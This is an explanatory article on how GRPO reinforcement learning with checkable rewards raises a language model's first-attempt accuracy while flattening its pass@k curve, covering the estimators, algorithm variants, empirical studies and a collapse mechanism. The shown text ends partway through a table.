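# Why GRPO training flattens a language model's pass@k curve, and how exploration methods try to prevent it

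## Pass@k, checkable rewards and how GRPO updates a model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models. A model attempts problems, and the algorithm adjusts the model according to how well the attempts went. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. It has since become the most widely used way to train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known final answer or programming problems with unit tests. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

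GRPO makes a model far more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. But when both models get hundreds of attempts at each problem, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) often solves as many problems as the trained one, or more. The pass@k curve plots the share of problems solved against k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. GRPO flattens this curve, so the trained model's curve starts higher than the base model's but rises less as k increases.

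Repeated attempts are useful when a checker is available, because a developer can generate a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests. They also matter for reinforcement learning, because a model can't learn from correct answers it never samples. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured success within eight attempts to judge whether various base models were ready for such training.

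### Responses, sampling and the checker

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Training algorithms work with the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per token (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*).

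A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, or 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one. Many evaluations also apply a "top-p" cut, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.95.

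The checker takes the prompt and the finished response and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, define the success probability p on a problem as the total probability that the model places on responses the checker accepts. This is the chance that one sampled response is marked correct, and it depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. It also reflects the checker's errors. In mathematics, the checker usually compares only final answers, so faulty reasoning that ends in the right number counts as a success. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, warn that such lucky guesses matter more as the number of attempts grows. Unit tests for code are much harder to pass by accident.

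### Pass@k

One attempt at a problem fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over all its problems. It equals the expected coverage, which is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied pass@k to Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. On three of the problems, its chances of success per attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The chance of solving the easiest of these at least once rises from 90% to 99% with a second attempt. For the middle one it reaches 84% after ten attempts, and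 for the hardest it is still 39% after a hundred.

Nobody observes p directly, so pass@k needs an estimate. An evaluator could draw k responses per problem and record whether any was right, but a single trial of that kind is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew n responses, with n at least as large as k (they used n = 200 and k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

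where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts every possible set of k responses from the n, and the numerator counts the sets that contain only wrong ones. The formula thus gives the fraction of k-sized draws with at least one success, which is how *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, using an example with 50 correct responses out of 200. There the estimate of pass@1 is 0.25 and that of pass@10 is 0.948.

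Chen and colleagues show that putting c/n in place of p in the simple formula underestimates pass@k on average. The error is small in the example with 50 successes (0.944 instead of 0.948), but it can be much larger on hard problems. With one correct response out of 200, the unbiased estimate of pass@100 is 0.5, because half of all possible draws of 100 include that response, while the simple formula gives 0.39. Hard problems with a handful of successes largely determine the curve's height at large k. Even the unbiased estimate is noisy for these problems, since a new batch of 200 responses could easily contain no correct responses, or three.

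A count of zero successes also shows only that the model failed to solve the problem in that number of attempts. More attempts could still produce a solution, because a model gives every token some probability unless a top-p cut removes it. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would hit on a solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so calling a problem "unsolvable" for a model requires stating the number of attempts.

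### How two curves can cross

In an invented benchmark of 100 problems, the base model has p = 0.05 on every problem. After training, the model has p = 0.6 on 60 problems and p = 0 on the other 40. Base coverage is 1 − 0.95^k, and trained coverage is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4^k).

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 60.0% |
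| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 60.0% |

The trained model's pass@1 is seven times the base model's. By the fourth attempt, the trained model has solved nearly all the problems it will ever solve, while the base model keeps solving more and overtakes it just before k = 18.

Pass@1 alone does not determine this result. A model with p = 0.36 on all 100 problems would have the same pass@1 as the trained model but would solve 97% of the problems within eight attempts. The shape of the curve depends on how p is distributed over the problems. For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when p is the same for every problem. At the opposite extreme, a model that always solves some problems and never solves the rest has a horizontal curve. Training that pushes each problem's p towards either 0 or 1 therefore flattens the curve, whatever its effect on pass@1.

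A curve can flatten even when training does no harm. If training had left the 40 neglected problems at p = 0.05 instead of 0, the trained model would score 38% at one attempt and 98.5% at 64, staying ahead of the base model throughout. Its curve would still be flatter, rising by about 60 points compared with the base model's 91, because it starts higher and coverage cannot exceed 100%. If the trained curve only meets the base curve at large k, training has reduced the number of attempts needed without changing how many problems the model can solve given enough attempts. If the trained curve drops below the base curve, p must have fallen on at least one problem. But p can also fall on some problems without the curve dropping below, because large gains on other problems can hide those losses in the average.

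The comparison also depends on sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models (679 million parameters) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since many attempts help only if they differ from each other. Yue and colleagues, whose measured curves cross much as in the example, sampled both the base and trained models at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and a different temperature could move the crossing point. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct response among the k, which is realistic for code with tests but much less so for a mathematics question that a user wants answered. Yue and colleagues therefore use it to test which problems a model can solve given enough attempts, and don't claim that it measures practical usefulness.

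### One GRPO step

GRPO is a policy gradient method, where "policy" means the model being trained. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, reduces the update in these methods to the product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make a sampled response more likely. The second is a number for how good the response was. The update makes the response more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number is called the advantage when it measures the response against an average. GRPO consists of a rule for computing advantages and some limits on how much the model may change.

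**Sampling and scoring.** For each problem in a batch, the software samples G complete responses, called rollouts, from the current model. Group sizes of 8 and 16 are common. The checker gives each rollout a reward R of 1 or 0.

**Computing advantages.** GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation).

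Suppose that 2 out of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because the mean is subtracted from each reward. In general, with c correct rollouts out of G, a correct one gets √((G − c)/c) and a wrong one gets −√(c/(G − c)), so a single correct rollout among eight would get +2.65. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a mistake partway through a correct response gets the same advantage as the step that fixed it.

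If the eight rollouts are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about the problem from that group. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. For a problem with p = 0.05, all eight rollouts are wrong about two times in three.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when a problem's group contains both correct and wrong rollouts, GRPO's first update for that problem is exactly the difference between two averages, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first average is over the parameter directions that favour the correct rollouts, and the second, which is subtracted, is over those that favour the wrong ones. The standard deviation is largest when the group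 is evenly split and zero when all its rollouts are correct or all are wrong, which affects which problems dominate training.

**The clipped update.** Rollouts are expensive to generate, so implementations often take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the model is no longer quite the one that generated the rollouts. To keep track, the software computes for each token a ratio r, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The quantity to maximise for each token is

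min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" forces r into the stated range and ε is usually 0.2. Take a token in a correct rollout that had probability 0.50 at sampling. Once its probability passes 0.60, the expression stops growing, its gradient is zero, and the token gets no further push from this batch. In a wrong rollout the push stops once the probability drops below 0.40. Clipping never blocks a correction in the other direction. Nor is it a hard wall, since updates for other tokens can still carry a probability past the limit.

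On the first gradient step on each batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). How much clipping matters depends on how many updates a run makes on each batch. The original GRPO experiment made one update per batch, so in principle clipping never had an effect, while *DAPO*, a later variant discussed below, makes sixteen.

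**The KL penalty.** The original algorithm also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. GRPO estimates it for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's weight.

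Many RLVR runs set β to zero, which drops the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that in earlier work, where a second neural network scored the responses, the penalty kept the model close to the kind of text that network could score accurately. A program that compares final answers does not lose accuracy as the model's style drifts. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory that the reference model would occupy, but it removes the only term in the objective that explicitly ties the trained model to the base model.

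### Where GRPO came from, and its close relatives

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard method, that needs less computation. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward for a partly written response, and uses the prediction as the baseline for its advantages. GRPO replaces this network with the average reward of the group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, set β to 0.04, and started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

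This was not strictly RLVR, because a learned reward model scored the responses. Pairing GRPO with automatic checkers became prominent a year later with DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. But the 2024 paper had already reported that training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many responses while leaving pass@k unchanged. It suggested that the model might have become more reliable without becoming fundamentally more capable.

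Several variants followed, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes them as GRPO with one or two terms changed. "GRPO-style" training usually takes in at least these:

- **Dr. GRPO** ("GRPO done right"), from Liu and colleagues, drops the division by the standard deviation. It also drops a division by response length, which in the original softens the penalty per token on long wrong answers.
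- **RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each rollout with the average of the *other* rollouts in its group. *Back to Basics* (2024) promoted it for language models and credits the estimator to work from 2019. It differs from subtracting the group mean only by a constant factor, G/(G − 1).
- **DAPO**, presented by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University in *DAPO* (2025), keeps GRPO's advantage formula but discards uniform groups and samples new problems until the batch is full. It also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, removes the KL penalty and gives every token equal weight regardless of the length of its response.

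For the group with 2 correct rollouts out of 8, the advantages come out as follows.

| Method | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO and DAPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |

All of them score a response only against its siblings, and all of them give a uniform group an advantage of zero.

The practical effect of these differences is less clear. The DAPO researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, against 30% with plain GRPO. They added their changes one after another, so the measured contribution of each depends partly on the order. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step runs on a 1-billion-parameter model in which Dr. GRPO finished at 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for the standard method, a gap no bigger than the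 difference between two random seeds. Such short runs cannot rule out effects that build up over thousands of steps. Both comparisons also measure only single-attempt accuracy, and the crossing example shows that this is compatible with almost any result at k = 64.

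## How the pass@k curve changes after GRPO training

*DeepSeekMath* found early on that training improved majority votes but not pass@k. Modest shifts in how often a model gives each answer can produce this result. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A majority vote takes the most common final answer, so over many responses it will usually pick the wrong one, even though 16 responses include at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time. If training raises the correct answer to 45% and lowers the wrong one to 30%, the vote will usually be correct, but pass@16 barely changes. However, *DeepSeekMath* tested only one model on two benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school word problems. It also suggests that its narrow set of training questions and plain sampling method might partly explain the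 result.

### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues ran the comparison on many more models. For mathematics, they used models from an open-source project that trained them with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only correct answers. The base models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They drew 128 responses per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the small competition sets, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompt, without worked examples.

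The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32B base model solved roughly 24 more problems than the trained model at k = 128, a lead of about 9 percentage points. Two models with strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started with a lead of up to nearly 30 points but lost it at large k. Code models and a model that answers questions about images produced curves of the same shape. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues reported the same result from a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a far more capable reasoning model from Mistral.

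They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems to see how the pass@k curve changes during training. The table shows the results, in per cent, on the training problems, on 821 held-out problems from the same source, and on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
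|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on held-out problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps mostly improved accuracy on the training problems, where pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. On held-out problems, those steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. On MATH500, the model after 150 steps scored higher than the base model at both ends of the pass@k curve.

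### Which problems move

Averages don't show how results change on individual problems, so Yue and colleagues plotted how many Minerva problems the 7B model solved at each success rate. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates such as 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of exactly zero. The invented benchmark in the previous section showed the same pattern, with training pushing each problem's success rate towards 0% or 100%.

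On AIME 2024, the trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved those 19 and four others. On a range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 and the base model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

The researchers then examined whether the trained model's reasoning was already probable under the base model. They used perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

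exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token) ),

where P is the probability the base model gives each token in its context. A perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.8. They took two AIME 2024 problems and sampled 16 responses to each from both models. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range covered by the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce these reasoning paths and that training only made them more frequent.

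Two problems are a small sample for that claim. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so it can hide the step that matters. If a 1,000-token solution depended on one choice that the base model makes once in 10,000 attempts, that choice would raise the perplexity by less than 1%. The lists of solved problems are better evidence because they record whether the base model reached an answer.

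### Other algorithms, and distillation

Changing the algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same 7B model with GRPO, PPO, RLOO, DAPO, Reinforce++ and ReMax, then measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256, which they treated as a ceiling. On held-out problems, the shortfall was between 41 and 45 points for all six.

In their figures, the curves do not always cross by k = 256. At that k, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on held-out problems, slightly above the base model's 69.1%, and all six methods scored above the base model on MATH500. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k at large k, while a KL penalty lowered it. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature did not close its gap with the base model.

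Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's responses, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on responses from its much larger R1 model. The distilled model's curve was clearly above the base model's at every k they plotted, so it was possible for a 7B model to improve on these benchmarks even at large k. Unlike distillation, however, GRPO trains a model only on its own attempts.

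### Counting gains and losses

Two models can have equal coverage but solve different problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore sorted problems into four groups: those both models solved at least once (kept), those only the trained model solved (gained), those only the base model solved (lost), and those neither solved. The counts below, from the October 2026 version of the paper, cover mathematics, science, logic, factual questions and, for models up to 7B, a larger set of programming problems.

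| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, even for the ProRL models, which NVIDIA researchers trained for unusually long with a version of GRPO designed to maintain exploration. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 problems and gained 48. The 14B models lost far fewer problems, but they also started with higher coverage and were evaluated on fewer tests.

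Models up to 7B had 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem, the 14B models had 4,096, and on the other tasks the models had 1,024 or 2,048 attempts per problem. Even with this many samples, chance alone moves some problems between groups. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, each has a 63% chance of solving it in 8,192 samples, so the problem has a 23% chance of counting as lost and a 23% chance of counting as gained. When the models are equally good, this sampling noise adds equally to losses and gains. It is therefore unlikely to produce 175 losses and 48 gains, just as 223 coin tosses are unlikely to produce 175 heads.

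Noise does affect any statistic computed only on problems the base model solved. If researchers select those problems and score the base model using the same samples, it gets 100% by construction, and the trained model can only tie or lose. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) avoids this by using one set of base-model samples to classify problems and a separate set to measure pass@k. It predicts that the losses at large k fall mainly on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts, because training can neglect problems this hard even though the base model solves them fairly often within 256 attempts.

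Wu and colleagues also compared the models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, with up to 16,384 samples per problem. Results varied by task. In a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and its base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% by 2,048 attempts. In a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% at one attempt against the base model's 4%, but only 30% against 40% at 1,024. On three tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of samples tried. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also reports gains across the curve on ten algorithmic tasks, where training raised Qwen3-4B from 17.4% to 55.6% at one attempt and from 29.4% to 64.8% at 16, but it reports no results beyond 16 attempts.

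To separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions, for one copy and DAPO for the other. The results are in per cent.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned, pass@1 | DAPO, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | Fine-tuned, pass@256 | DAPO, pass@256 |
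|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 36.0 | 40.8 | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |

DAPO matched or beat fine-tuning at one attempt on all five benchmarks. At 256 attempts, fine-tuning matched or beat the base model on all five, while DAPO fell below it on three. On a sixth benchmark, OlympiadBench, coverage at 256 attempts rose from 78.2% to 81.8% with fine-tuning and fell to 72.9% with DAPO. Both methods used the same starting model and problems, so the choice of model or problems doesn't explain DAPO's losses. However, fine-tuning, like distillation, had written solutions to copy, and DAPO did not.

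Coverage also changed during training. Wu and colleagues tracked a DAPO run on a 1.5B model and found that coverage of AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% at several intermediate checkpoints, then fell to 66.7% by step 300. On OlympiadBench, the number of gained problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number of lost problems rose from 22 to 61. Evaluating only the final model can therefore miss gains from earlier in the run.

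### Lucky guesses

At large k, a model can score well without reasoning well. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, but this baseline is awkwardly high because researchers compare models on AIME at k = 1,024.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found an even clearer case in a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got every problem right at least once. They propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given success rate τ, which they call Cover@τ. If G(τ) is that share, then

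pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

So pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1 the weights are equal. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model solves problems at all.

Higher thresholds favour the trained models. On five types of mathematics problem that differed from the training examples, GRPO raised the share solved at least 20% of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%. However, a threshold does not distinguish a guess from a sound solution that the model rarely finds. A developer with good tests could use a program that the model writes correctly once in 200 attempts, but Cover@τ at 20% would count that problem as unsolved.

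In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify guesses directly. They argue that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, and that pass@k therefore overstates what these models can do. In one example, an AIME problem about a rhombus, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the shape was a square, misplaced its centre, and still reached the correct answer, 480. In another, the model set up a calculation with a wrong formula and wrong entries, then stated the correct answer, 104, without doing the calculation.

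Wen and colleagues' measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts a response as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. Because there were too many responses for people to check, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each one three times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules for approving the reasoning, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

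Under plain pass@k, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with the trained model, DAPO-32B, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more useful because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

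Wen and colleagues also explain why a checker that looks only at answers can still improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that a response with sound reasoning ends in the correct answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, q the share of responses with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large group, the average GRPO advantage is (1 − q)(α − β)/σ for sound responses and −q(α − β)/σ for unsound ones. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the averages are +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it is more likely than unsound reasoning to give the correct answer. This is a reason to expect better reasoning on problems where the model sometimes succeeds, but it doesn't establish whether the model will solve more problems in total.

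The empirical claim depends on the judge detecting faulty reasoning, and a later audit found that it often doesn't. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, introduced errors into 720 correct solutions. In one version, they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of these altered ones. Two larger judges also accepted altered solutions as often as the originals. The average difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 for newer ones.

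A single changed number in a long solution is a subtle error, and the judge may still catch obvious errors like the one about the rhombus. The audit does not rule out that Qwen2.5-32B guessed more than DAPO-32B. But the judge's instructions also list missing steps as a fault, so the judge could mark down a base model for writing short solutions. The size of the gap in CoT-Pass@K is therefore hard to interpret.

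Hand checks by Yue and colleagues give some support to the other side. They read every correct response to the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the 7B base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 out of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 out of 6. These samples are small, and the AIME check covered the 7B models, whereas Wen and colleagues' main result concerns the 32B pair.

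Programming problems provide stronger evidence than mathematics problems because guesses rarely pass unit tests. Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross on programming problems too. But AceReason-Nemotron's developers, cited by Wen and colleagues, reported that it kept its lead over the base model on LiveCodeBench v6 in tests of up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues tested the 7B version on the same benchmark with 2,048 attempts and found it about level with its base model, at 63.4% against 64.1%. Across the three programming sets, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 16 problems and lost 37. Guessing may exaggerate the base models' advantage in mathematics, but it is unlikely to explain these losses.

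### Zero successes, small benchmarks and answer formats

A run of n failures doesn't show that p is zero, but it does limit how large p is likely to be. If p were as high as u, a run of n failures would have probability (1 − u)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. After 128 failures, p could still be as high as 2.3%. After 8,192 failures, Wu and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.037%, or about one success in 2,700 attempts. The extra problems at zero in Yue and colleagues' Minerva histogram may therefore include some that the trained model would solve with a few hundred more attempts.

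The number of problems matters as well as the number of samples. On a 30-problem benchmark such as AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 points. In the comparison with fine-tuning, DAPO's improvement on AIME 2024 is a single problem. In Yue and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, the 7B model lost four problems and gained none. This is weak evidence by itself, because all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight if gains and losses were equally likely. Drawing more responses measures performance on the same 30 problems more precisely, but doesn't show how the models would do on others. The results on Minerva, which has 272 problems, and Wu and colleagues' totals, which cover about 3,000 problems per model, deserve more weight.

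Drawing many samples also magnifies the effect of the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly accepted one response in 5,000, a model given 8,192 samples would have an 81% chance of getting credit for a problem it never solved. This error probably helps base models more, since Wu and colleagues found that base models give more varied final answers, which creates more chances for a false match.

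Rules about answer format usually put base models at a disadvantage. On Reasoning Gym, Wu and colleagues found that the checker often rejected the base model's answers because of their formatting, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters or a factorisation with exponents where the checker required repeated multiplication. ProRL had trained on these puzzles and generally followed the required format. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and made the answer extraction more tolerant before comparing the models, so the gains they report remain after this correction. Without it, a model that had only learned the right notation would appear to solve new problems.

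The limit on response length has a similar effect, because a response that runs out of tokens before stating its answer counts as wrong. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised this limit in one test, pass@64 rose by more than fifty points with no change to the model. Training can also change how long responses are. ProRL's responses to mathematics problems averaged about 6,500 tokens, compared with 10,400 for its base model. A tight limit would cut off more of the base model's attempts and make training look better at every k.

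## Why one correct solution crowds out the others

A problem often has several correct solutions. A model might solve an equation by factoring or by trying small whole numbers, and a checker that compares final answers accepts both. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's correct responses on one such approach. This doesn't directly lower pass@k on that problem, because pass@k depends only on p, the total probability of all correct responses. It is more likely to lower pass@k on other problems, where the abandoned approach may be the only one that works.

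### What the objective leaves open

Without a KL penalty, RLVR maximises p averaged over the training problems. Lochab and colleagues prove that every distribution with all its probability on correct responses reaches the maximum. A model that always factors scores as well as one that uses both methods equally often, so the objective doesn't reward keeping both. GRPO's advantages don't reward it either, since every correct rollout in a group receives the same advantage.

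A KL penalty removes this indifference. When the objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, the best possible distribution has a known formula, which Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, take as the starting point for their analysis:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for response y, R(y) is the reward of 1 or 0, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.2, exp(1/β) is about 148. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01, the correct responses get a total weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 and the wrong ones have a weight of 0.99, so p becomes 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 0.60. If the original 0.01 was split between one solution at 0.008 and another at 0.002, their probabilities become about 0.48 and 0.12, so the ratio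 between them is still four to one.

A model that reached this optimum would have a higher p on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so its pass@k curve would never fall below the reference model's. The narrowing must therefore come from how training moves towards the optimum. Real runs also stop far short of it. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the formula would multiply the weight of correct responses by about 72 billion, making p almost exactly 1 on any problem that the reference model solves even once in a million attempts.

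*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same objective and attributes the narrowing to two biases. One of them, "reinforcement bias", is that a correct response gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. In the example above, the two solutions gain 0.47 and 0.12. As before, both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and their ratio stays at four to one, so this bias alone cannot explain why one solution displaces another.

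"Selection bias" can make common correct solutions crowd out rare ones. Training can reward a correct response only if it samples that response, and common responses are more likely to be sampled. Suppose a problem has three correct solutions, with probabilities 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. If sampling has found all three, the formula with β = 0.2 raises the rarest from 0.01 to 0.025. If sampling has missed the rarest, the formula treats it like a wrong answer and cuts it to 0.00017, while the other two rise to 0.76 and 0.23.

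### The collapse cycle

GRPO takes many small steps and samples again before each batch, which lets small differences build up. Lochab and colleagues describe the result as a four-step cycle. They use "solution" to mean a cluster of responses that share a reasoning strategy, since two long responses are almost never identical.

The cycle starts when GRPO samples a group of G rollouts. A solution with probability π appears G × π times on average, and the probability that it doesn't appear at all is (1 − π)^G. With eight rollouts, the values for the three solutions are as follows.

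| Probability of the solution | Average rollouts per group | Groups that miss it |
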